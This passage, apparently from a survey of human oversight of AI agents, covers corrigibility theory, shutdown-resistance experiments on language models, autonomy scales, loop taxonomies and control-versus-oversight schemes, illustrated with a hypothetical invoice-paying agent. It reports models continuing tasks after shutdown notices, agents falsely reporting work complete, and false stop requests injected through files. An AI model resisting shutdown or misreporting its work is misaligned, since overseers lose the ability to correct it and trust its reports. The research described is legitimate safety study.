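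The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps exploring. Interruptions must be somewhat random at first and become fully reliable only in the limit. The designers must also have given the agent the right reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their result extends to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, which is how developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models. They also left open the case of scheduled stops, where an agent should prepare for the stop, for example by leaving its work in good order before a 2 a.m. shutdown.

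### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and ensures that any agents it creates are also corrigible. They studied a simple case by looking for a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed a button and work normally otherwise.

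The score for shutting down is hard to set. If it is too low, the agent has a reason to prevent the press, and if it is too high, it has a reason to cause one. Soares and colleagues examined a proposed solution called utility indifference, which adds a correction:

score after a press = score for shutting down + f

f = expected score if nobody presses the button − expected score for shutting down

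If normal work is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 0, then f is 100, and the agent expects the same total whether it works or shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it would not give up any useful work just to change the chance of a press.

But the same correction removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the invoice agent is about to create the nightly payment job, and making the job obey a shutdown would take effort that lowers the value of the agent's normal work from 100 to 99. With that effort, the agent gets 99 instead of 100 if nobody presses the button, and f adjusts so that it also expects 99 instead of 100 if someone does. It therefore skips the effort, however much damage an unstoppable job could do. The correction can also give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news,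 because it evaluates its plans as if the button will never be pressed. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem remained "wide-open".

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since given a more general argument. His version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out one of Thornley's theorems, which rests on six assumptions about the agent:

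- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
- It does not mind exchanging one outcome for another that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

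Such an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and it will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it describes the agents people should worry about. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working but prefer to stop once someone asks. A request also gives it new information, since people rarely order an urgent shutdown without a reason. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not satisfy the sixth assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thorstad replies that this training is needed only if the agent is otherwise willing to ignore people's requests, and the theorem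 does not prove that it is.

Thornley's own solution is to remove the preference that causes the trouble. He proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so they have no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter run. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in this way to collect coins in small grid games. The agents chose almost at random between shorter and longer games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. But they would choose the short game about half the time even if the long one offered far more coins. Thorstad considers this a serious drawback, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge it.

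*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite, giving an agent the goal of being shut down so that it will stop instead of doing harm if it escapes human control. Such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, though the paper argues that this danger is less serious than it seems.

Developers can also instruct a model not to resist. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Language models do not maximise a fixed score in the way most of these theorems assume, so only experiments can show how well they follow such a rule.

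### Shutdown experiments on language models

The nonprofit Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment and published the first results in 2025. According to Thorstad, the researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

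The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When also told that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other" reduced the rate to 2%.

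Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models may have been confused about their priorities. The models had a task to finish, and nothing in the original prompt explained why the shutdown mattered more. When the DeepMind team told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained the shutdown by saying that a more capable system would replace the model.

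Confusion probably explains much of the original result, but it explains less well why Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after a fairly clear instruction. Confusion is also a problem for operators, who may have to word a stop instruction in a hurry. Thorstad also questions how far the result generalises, because it comes from one kind of task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and because most of the resistance that remained under explicit instructions came from a single model.

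In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in more varied situations. They inserted a request to stop at different points in records of agents working on 150 software tasks and coding sessions, then recorded what each model did next. The six requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

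Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to obey a stop message 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% in the recorded coding sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. Grok 4.6 reached at most 0.4%, but its tests differ too much from Grok 4's to show how much it had improved. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the worst result, at 11.7%.

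How often models stopped depended on the wording of the request and the setting. In the coding sessions, Qwen failed to stop after 18.2% of the plainest requests. Across all the models, a message cancelling the task was the most effective in every setting. Some models read the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In other cases the model doubted that the request was genuine or prioritized the task. In the coding sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt about the sender cannot explain those failures.

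Biyani and colleagues also ran the requests without any signature check, and separately hid false stop requests in files and search results that the agents read. These are the results for the second set of tasks, in which agents work by typing commands to a computer:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped by a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
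| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

A model that ignores a stop request when it can't check the signature may be sensibly cautious, since anyone could have written the request. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of such requests, but it obeyed every one it could verify and almost never obeyed a false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped in both situations, so an attacker could easily interrupt its work.

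These tests measure only how a model responds after it receives a request. They do not show whether an agent would try to keep people from making the request, or how it would behave if training had given it a harmful goal. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other models judged the transcripts and found it easy to identify the two sets of benchmark tasks as evaluations, though the coding sessions looked about as natural as real use.

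For the invoice company, a false stop request could be as troublesome as an ignored one, because its agent reads email from strangers and any of them could write "stop all payments". The company can require a signature on stop messages, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for authorised commands in general. In an emergency, it should end the process and withdraw the bank key, since neither step depends on how the agent judges a message.

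## Classifications by the human's position

Many classifications sort oversight measures by the human's position relative to the agent's work, an idea much older than AI agents. For example, the finance manager and the clerk who reads the alerts both supervise the invoice agent. The agent cannot make a payment over 5,000 euros without the manager or a deputy, but it carries on as usual if the clerk is absent.

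### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea robots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces today's autonomy scales back to this scale. Sheridan also developed the theory of supervisory control, in which people supervise an automated system that operates a machine instead of operating it themselves. He divided their work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the work, intervening, and learning from the result. At the invoice company, writing the payment policy is planning and teaching, and revising it after a fraud is learning.

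Sheridan revised the scale in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 4 it suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person.

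The three researchers applied these levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be highly automated at one stage and not at another. The invoice agent reads and matches invoices by itself, but it is only at level 5 when it proposes a payment of 20,000 euros.

### The loop terms

A control loop is a cycle in which a controller observes a system, acts on it and observes the result. In aviation, a pilot is "out of the loop" if they have left the flying to the autopilot and lost track of what it is doing. In the debate about autonomous weapons, a person is usually "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets the person has chosen. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. US Defense Department policy, which Singh and Szajnfarber quote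 in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Machine learning researchers use "human in the loop" for other arrangements, such as a person who constantly labels the training examples that a system is least sure about. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists also use it for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation but may never do anything. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, blame such inconsistent use for confusion in universities, government and industry about what kind of supervision people mean.

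### Ranking agents by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by what the user does and avoids terms such as "human in the loop". It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another agent. IMDA draws on this five-step scale but uses four steps.

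| Level and user's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the user can do | Nearest step in IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plan and direct all the work, calling on the agent for help | A person reviews and approves every action |
| 2. Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and take over from the agent at any time | The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and a person can take over |
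| 3. Consultant | Give feedback, request changes or pause the agent, often without being able to take over | None |
| 4. Approver | Remove obstacles and sign off consequential actions | The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as payments above a set amount |
| 5. Observer | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit it afterwards |

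Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that receives the same request at every level, to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user might hand the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis. At level 3, the agent writes a plan and revises it if the user objects. At level 4, it shows the plan only for information and interrupts the user to get a password or confirm the report's format. At level 5, it delivers a finished report.

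The invoice agent is at level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues and on the third of IMDA's steps, because it makes small payments by itself and refers large ones to the finance manager. If the company had a clerk confirm every payment, the agent would drop to IMDA's second step. It would arguably stay at level 4, however, because the clerk would approve more actions without sharing the planning or the work.

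One agent can also operate at several levels, in which case a buyer would learn very little about its oversight from a single level for the whole agent. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the proposed solution, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

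Like Zhu and Cai, Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, and they regard autonomy as a design decision. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues ties autonomy more closely to capability, in that higher levels of autonomy come as AI becomes more capable. The design view fits the invoice agent better, because the company can change the agent's level of autonomy by editing one line of the payment policy.

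Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would need to renew the certificate if any of these changed. To determine the level, testers would first run the agent without help. If it missed a set success rate, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. But a more capable agent needs less help, so this test would partly measure capability, which the researchers wanted to keep separate from autonomy. They acknowledge that a lower level may not mean less risk. If a level 4 agent can do something dangerous after one click from its user, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can do it alone.

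Classifications based on user roles also don't cover how far an agent may direct other agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts this ability at the top of its five-level scale. At level A2, agents act only after approval. At A3, they act alone within set limits, and at A4 they can also delegate limited authority to other agents.

### Gates and switches

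Neither the user-role scale nor IMDA's version has an obvious place for a veto window, such as a one-hour hold on payments at the bank. Baum and Laux base their taxonomy on the difference between a veto and an approval.

Baum and Laux define the two loop positions by the person's causal role in a decision process. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux call the first role constitutive and the second corrective, and compare them to a gate and a switch.

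The older ten-level scale crosses this line between levels 5 and 6, where the change appears as just another small increase in automation. The manager might see the same invoice on the same screen at both levels. But if the manager is away, payments are held at level 5 and all go out at level 6. Baum and Laux offer their taxonomy as a complement to such scales, which still describe how much authority the machine has.

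A person who watches and decides not to intervene is in the loop if the process needs their sign-off, however routine the sign-off has become. If it doesn't, the person is on the loop, and their restraint makes no causal difference to that decision. Their watching can still be valuable, because they would have stopped a bad decision. When someone on the loop intervenes, they become necessary for that outcome, which helps explain why the two roles can feel alike in practice.

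The answer also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Similarly, the finance manager is in the loop for a payment of 20,000 euros but not for one of 900. A vendor who promises a "human in the loop" should therefore be able to name the decisions that require that human's approval.

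Baum and Laux distinguish three timings for a person on the loop:

- **Synchronous:** the person can intervene before a decision takes effect. The manager who can cancel a payment during the bank's one-hour hold is an example.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews decisions after they have taken effect and corrects the system's future behaviour, as when a clerk reads last week's payments and has a rule changed.
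- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits before the system acts and revises them later. The daily payment cap is an example if the company regularly reconsiders it.

The first two do not depend on the length of the delay. A review five minutes after the bank has sent a payment is asynchronous, while a check at the end of an hour's hold is synchronous. One of their examples of synchronous review with a delay is decisions "released only after batch review", but if the reviewer has to agree to the release, then by their definition the reviewer is a gate. The invoice company can classify its daily batch by finding out what happens to payments that nobody has reviewed.

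Baum and Laux restrict the anticipatory category to limits that someone sets for a particular use, while the system is in service, and can revise after seeing the results. Without these conditions, the category could include all software design, since every design choice limits what a system will do. The provider's runtime lasts from the system's release to its retirement, and within that period the deployer repeatedly configures, uses and inspects the system. A payment cap that the company adjusts each month is therefore anticipatory involvement, while a cap that the vendor has fixed permanently is design. The classification of human roles thus includes some permissions that the software applies when no person is present.

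### Independent judgement

Two people in the same causal position may think in very different ways. Baum and Laux therefore add a second dimension, which is whether a person's judgement is separate from the machine's or formed through it. They call the first complementary intelligence and the second hybrid intelligence. The test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement independently.

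| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a computer's risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case | A surgeon sees the boundaries between tissues through an augmented-reality display |
| On the loop | An operator watches warehouse robots and steps in when something looks wrong | A clinician's sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow an early-warning system |

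A finance manager who phones the supplier has an independent source of information. A manager who learned to recognize suspicious invoices mainly from the agent's alerts is closer to the clinician, and would probably miss the same frauds as the agent. Baum and Laux consider this last combination precarious because a person who corrects a system needs some way to assess it from outside. The managers differ in degree, and Baum and Laux leave open how to measure the difference.

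One scheme reserves "human oversight" for part of the on-the-loop category. It defines an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process, and is in a position to monitor it and intervene, in order to reduce its risks substantially. Having to click "approve" on every payment therefore does not by itself make a manager an overseer. The rationale is that someone whose action keeps a process running is part of it, and may lack the distance to judge it. This use of the term is unusual and conflicts with schemes that treat approval as a standard form of oversight.

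One person can still hold both roles, and in a small company often has to. A finance manager might approve payments during the week and then check all the week's approvals on Friday, including their own. Baum and Laux suggest having somebody independent look for patterns across many decisions, or having the software show approvers where their decisions differ from an independent benchmark, but neither measure removes the conflict of interest in reviewing one's own decisions.

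### Anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops the anticipatory category more fully. It argues that people cannot supervise agents adequately just by reacting to what the agents do, because checking every action defeats the purpose of using an agent and later review may come too late.

The main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, and each refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the request is unimportant. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising students and would have objected, but no single refusal revealed the pattern.

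The account draws on meaningful human control, for which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions in 2018. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand it and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. Later work distinguished immediate reasons from more distant ones. A self-driving car may respond to immediate reasons by braking and merging correctly, but not respond to its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The correspondence agent fails in a similar way.

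Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write down the more distant reasons in a "normative agenda". This agenda lists the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must turn to a person. The invoice policy already covers the limits and the referrals to the finance manager. A fuller agenda might add that the company does not want small suppliers to wait longer than large ones. They present anticipatory oversight as an addition to live supervision that also specifies when live supervision should begin.

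Each round of work begins with a specification phase, in which the person writes or revises the agenda. The agent then works within it, and in the inspection phase the person compares what the agent did with what the agenda was meant to achieve. Inspection often reveals a commitment that the person held but had never written down, as with the students. In terms of Sheridan's five functions, the person uses planning, teaching and learning to do much of what monitoring no longer can.

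Each round can fail at four points, and Baum and colleagues use these points to determine who should be held responsible for the harm. The invoice examples are hypothetical.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The policy lets the agent change a supplier's email address | The person or company in charge of the agent |
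| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The system ignores the instruction about small suppliers because it only accepts payment limits | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent's behaviour does not follow the agenda | The agent pays a large invoice without referring it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's work with the agenda | The company keeps complete logs and never reads them | The person or company in charge, or the provider if its logs make the comparison impossible |

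Harm can also occur when everyone has done their part. Baum and colleagues argue that the person in charge still owes those affected an explanation, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame, which depends on fault.

Baum and colleagues accept that their method may create an illusion of control, since a company could write an impressive agenda, hold regular inspections and keep all the records without changing what its agent does. They reply that the method at least gives people ways to recognise the illusion. A serious agenda contains reasons as well as rules, a serious inspection covers whole courses of action, and those in charge remain answerable even if the paperwork is in order.

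The reply is only partly convincing. An outside auditor could not tell whether someone had inspected seriously or only signed a form without the agent's logs and the time to read them. People also demand explanations mostly after harm has occurred. The account is philosophical and includes no experiment testing whether people who write and revise agendas catch more problems than those who don't. It also covers only one person in charge of one or more agents, so it does not settle what happens when agents with different owners deal with each other.

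Baum and colleagues require that the person in charge be able to express reasons in the agenda, check the agent's work against them, and make revisions that reliably take effect. They do not assume that current technology meets these requirements, and they cite a test of deployed agents by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. They conclude that organisations should postpone a high-risk deployment if the system cannot meet the requirements.

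### The human over the loop

Anticipatory oversight resembles the "human over the loop" in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025). The paper classifies the human's position first by who must act to complete the loop. If both the human and the AI must act, the human is in the loop, for example by approving one plan or choosing among several. If the AI can act alone and a human oversees it, the position depends on the human's access to the system's controls.

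Direct access puts the person on the loop. It includes vetoing an action before it is final and supervising the system as it operates. Indirect access puts the person over the loop. They can change the system's general behavior, for instance by telling it to be more cautious, or give feedback after it has acted. The over-the-loop category therefore overlaps with anticipatory involvement but seems wider. Baum and Laux would classify the feedback as asynchronous. Both schemes place the finance manager's approval in the loop, but one places the payment cap over the loop and the other places it on the loop.

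Singh and Szajnfarber's classification also covers AI that supervises people. In their simulation of a vehicle crossing a minefield, one arrangement let the AI overrule a human's judgement that a road was clear if the AI was considerably more confident. Others had the human approve the AI's judgement, veto its choice of road, or set how cautious it should be.

Performance depended on the arrangement, the surroundings and how the two interacted. The mixed arrangements did not simply fall between the human-only and AI-only ones. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others. The "humans" followed simple programmed rules, so the simulation cannot show which arrangement real people would use best. But it suggests that an organisation could not learn how well a human and an AI will work together by testing the AI alone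 or by choosing a position from a list.

### What makes a position effective

A person with the right to veto every payment an AI agent makes may still fail to stop any of the wrong ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can reduce risk effectively only under four conditions.

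The first is causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone whose stop button doesn't work. The second is epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough to recognise a risk and what to do about it, though their knowledge need not be perfect. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's attention would wander. The last is fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

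These conditions can reveal weaknesses that the human's position alone would not. In the fraud with the planted email address, the finance manager has the power to refuse the new bank account and intends to prevent fraud, but lacks epistemic access because the supplier's record contains the attacker's address. A second approver who sees the same record would add little. A manager with approval fatigue may have all the necessary information but lack the attention to use it.

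Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. They summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". So a company cannot make someone responsible just by giving them the job. A manager who had no way to discover the fraud is not an effective overseer and cannot fairly be blamed for it, although Baum and colleagues would still expect an explanation from whoever was in charge of the agent.

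*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned and trained them, so a clerk who happens to notice an odd payment is not performing oversight in this sense. The framework came out of a research seminar on effective human oversight, held at Dagstuhl, Germany, in summer 2025 (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026).

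Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, whereas the four conditions concern the person overseeing the system. The invoice company can use the first test for ordinary errors because it has about two wrong payments a day to count. It would learn little from that test about a fraud that someone attempts once in five years, so it would have to check the four conditions in advance, perhaps by staging the fraud and watching what the manager does.

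The framework also describes three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires them to notice inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires them to correct the system when it is wrong and rely on it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. A manager who stopped every fraudulent payment but also refused one genuine payment in five would be good at detecting errors without achieving synergy.

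## Classifications by timing, purpose and institutional level

The human's position relative to the loop is less useful for describing people who supervise an agent from a distance. The invoice company's directors decide whether to use the agent, and an outside auditor may look at its payments a year later. Baum and Laux would probably place the directors and the auditor on the loop, along with the clerk who can cancel a payment within the hour. Other classifications separate these people by when they act, what they aim to achieve, or which level of an organisation they belong to.

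### Separating control from oversight

Many writers use "control" and "oversight" with overlapping meanings. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it misbehaves, which makes oversight a part of control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) instead treats them as two separate kinds of "supervision". Under its definitions, control is operational and happens before or while a system runs, whereas oversight is a matter of policy and governance, or happens afterwards, or both. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often detects them, corrects them or creates an incentive to avoid future ones.

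Part of this distinction comes from research on company boards. *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (Cullen and Brennan, 2017) separates the three terms by how much influence each implies. It draws on 25 interviews and a focus group with directors of investment funds. The financial firm that launches such a fund also chooses its directors and, in practice, its investment managers, and the fund usually has no employees. The directors are legally responsible for the fund but have little power. Cullen and Brennan conclude that the directors can only oversee the fund, while the firm controls and monitors it.

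A company that rents its agent from a vendor may be in a similar position, because it is responsible for the payments but cannot retrain the model. Cullen and Brennan warn of an "expectations gap" when shareholders and regulators assume that a board controls something it can only oversee. A regulator could make the same mistake about a deployer.

Manheim and Homewood classify control and oversight using a grid of three periods and three layers, rather than by influence. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum developed the grid for autonomous weapons. The technical layer is the system itself, the socio-technical layer is the people working with it, and the governance layer is the institutions that set rules for both. Manheim and Homewood assign four of the nine cells to control and the other five to oversight.

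| Layer | Before operation | During operation | After operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight: the directors decide whether to use the agent | Oversight: the directors hear of a rise in fraud and order a review | Oversight: an outside auditor examines the year's payments |
| Socio-technical | Control: the finance manager sets payment limits | Control: the manager approves a payment of 20,000 euros | Oversight: a clerk reads last week's payments |
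| Technical | Control: the vendor removes a tool the agent does not need | Control: a program slows the payments when errors rise | Oversight: a program searches old logs for duplicate payments |

Manheim and Homewood also classify oversight as active or passive, depending on whether people are continuously involved, and as preventative, remedial or non-reactive. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, is active and preventative. An anomaly detector that alerts a person is passive and preventative. Correcting a wrong decision after an appeal is remedial. Reporting a near miss may help prevent a repetition, though it doesn't repair anything.

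Manheim and Homewood call some passive oversight "anticipatory" because the prospect of a later review gives managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand. Baum and colleagues use the same word for writing and revising the rules within which an agent acts, much of which Manheim and Homewood would count as control.

### Where the line between them moves

Suppose a clerk watches the invoice agent's payments live and can cancel any of them during the bank's one-hour hold. This work is operational and happens in real time, so it counts as control under the grid. But it also fits Manheim and Homewood's description of active oversight, in which a person monitors the system in real time and intervenes or fixes failures.

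They argue that the clerk does both oversight and control. Watching the payments is oversight, and it prevents harm only because it can trigger a control, in this case the cancellation. More generally, they argue that all preventative oversight needs control. This describes the clerk's work sensibly, but it no longer follows the grid, because watching live payments is neither a governance task nor done afterwards.

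Manheim and Homewood's lists of examples have the same difficulty. They place "variable autonomy", in which a person and a system can hand decisions to each other, under control, but "adaptive autonomy" under oversight. They acknowledge that variable autonomy blurs the distinction between control and oversight, since the person may step in only occasionally or make every important decision.

The same work can also be classed as either oversight or control, depending on what counts as the system. In one factory example, an automated line makes products and a human inspector passes or rejects each one. If the system is only the automated line, the inspector oversees it from outside and remedies its errors. If the system includes the inspector, it has a human in the loop, and the inspection is control.

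Manheim and Homewood reply that managers have to choose a boundary when they document the system. Whichever boundary they choose, managers should state what the inspection is for and how it achieves that. Manheim and Homewood add that the choice can affect how a company manages the system.

The invoice agent from the earlier example shows one way this could happen. The agent proposed two wrong payments a day, half of them reached the finance manager, and the manager caught 80% of those. If the company treats the manager as separate from the system, it tests the agent alone and records two errors a day. If it includes the manager, it tests them together and records 1.2 errors a day. The manager's fatigue then counts as a system fault that someone has to fix.

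This answer is adequate for a company that wants to keep consistent records, but less helpful to a regulator comparing two companies, because each may have drawn the boundary differently. A vendor whose contract required "oversight" could perhaps meet the requirement by moving the boundary on paper, without changing its controls.

For AI models, Manheim and Homewood choose to draw the system boundary around the whole model. When a reasoning model considers an unacceptable answer and then rejects it in its chain of thought, they therefore class the rejection as control during operation, although it looks like a review after the fact. They also count safety training and the developer's instructions as control. A user who fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing harmful requests has therefore defeated a control, which is different from using a model that never had one.

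### Documenting a measure

Since the labels can move, the most useful part of the scheme is probably its form for documenting each measure. It has seven fields, which the invoice company could fill in as follows for the finance manager's approvals:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Approval of payments over 5,000 euros |
| Timing and type | During operation; human control |
| Risks addressed | Fraud and large mistakes |
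| Human involvement | The manager or a deputy decides each case |
| Conditions for it to work | The reviewer sees the invoice and recent edits to the supplier's record, and has time to read them |
| How it can fail | Approval fatigue; a fraudster asks for several payments just under the limit |
| Review plan | Plant false invoices every month and count how many the reviewer catches |

A company would learn much more from this entry than from the word "control". It should also review the entry whenever it uses the agent in a new way. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This works only if someone notices, which may not happen if the car starts delivering goods with nobody inside.

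They suggest a simple metric for companies that have no better one: coverage × detection × remediation. For the finance manager's approvals, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Remediation is 1 because a refused payment never leaves the account. If a weekly review covers every payment and detects 90% of the errors, but the company recovers only a fifth of the money, the result is 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The review finds more errors but prevents less than half as much loss, if the errors are of similar size.

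Manheim and Homewood also adapt a five-level maturity model from Microsoft. At the lowest level, a company has not defined its risks, and they regard any controls it has as "safety-washing". At the highest level, the company publishes its risks and the measures against them before using a system, even internally, and keeps monitoring for new risks.

The scheme is mainly for developers and companies that deploy AI, though auditors and regulators can use it too. It covers AI systems in general and has no category for an agent that delegates work to other agents. A correct label also doesn't mean that a measure works. Manheim and Homewood note that even a program's developers often do not understand all the effects of a change to its code, so watching an AI model make the change in real time may reveal very little. Tests or formal proofs may be more useful. They doubt that either control or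 oversight will be enough for some future autonomous systems.

### Sorting measures by purpose

IAPS's *AI Agent Governance* (2025), an introductory guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts measures by the outcome they are supposed to achieve. It calls them "interventions" and has five categories:

| Purpose | What the measures should achieve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
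| Alignment | The agent acts in line with the intentions and interests of those it serves, and people have grounds to trust that it does | Matching an agent's attitude to risk to its user's; rewording its reasoning to remove any hidden messages |
| Control | The agent stays within set boundaries | Restricting its tools; shutdown; rollback |
| Visibility | People can observe and understand the agent | Agent IDs; activity logs |
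| Security and robustness | The agent withstands attacks and works reliably in difficult conditions | Sandboxes; limits on who may instruct it; tests with hostile inputs |
| Societal integration | Institutions can cope with the widespread use of agents | Liability rules; schemes that give everyone access to agents |

Alignment measures rely on the agent's own tendencies, while control measures do not. The invoice company's vendor could train the model to avoid suspicious payments, which is alignment, or the company could take away the model's payment tool, which is control and would work even if the training had failed. *AI Agent Governance* assigns alignment mostly to the model's developer and control mainly to deployers and the providers of outside services that agents use.

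The four kinds of measure do not correspond one-to-one with these categories. Shutdown and rollback belong to control, as does human approval, which the guide mentions as a control that deployers may delegate to users. Permissions fall under both control, which includes restrictions on tools, and security, which includes sandboxes. Monitoring is also split, since an activity log provides visibility, but a trusted model that watches an agent and blocks harmful actions is part of a "control protocol", a procedure for using an agent safely even if the agent is trying to deceive people.

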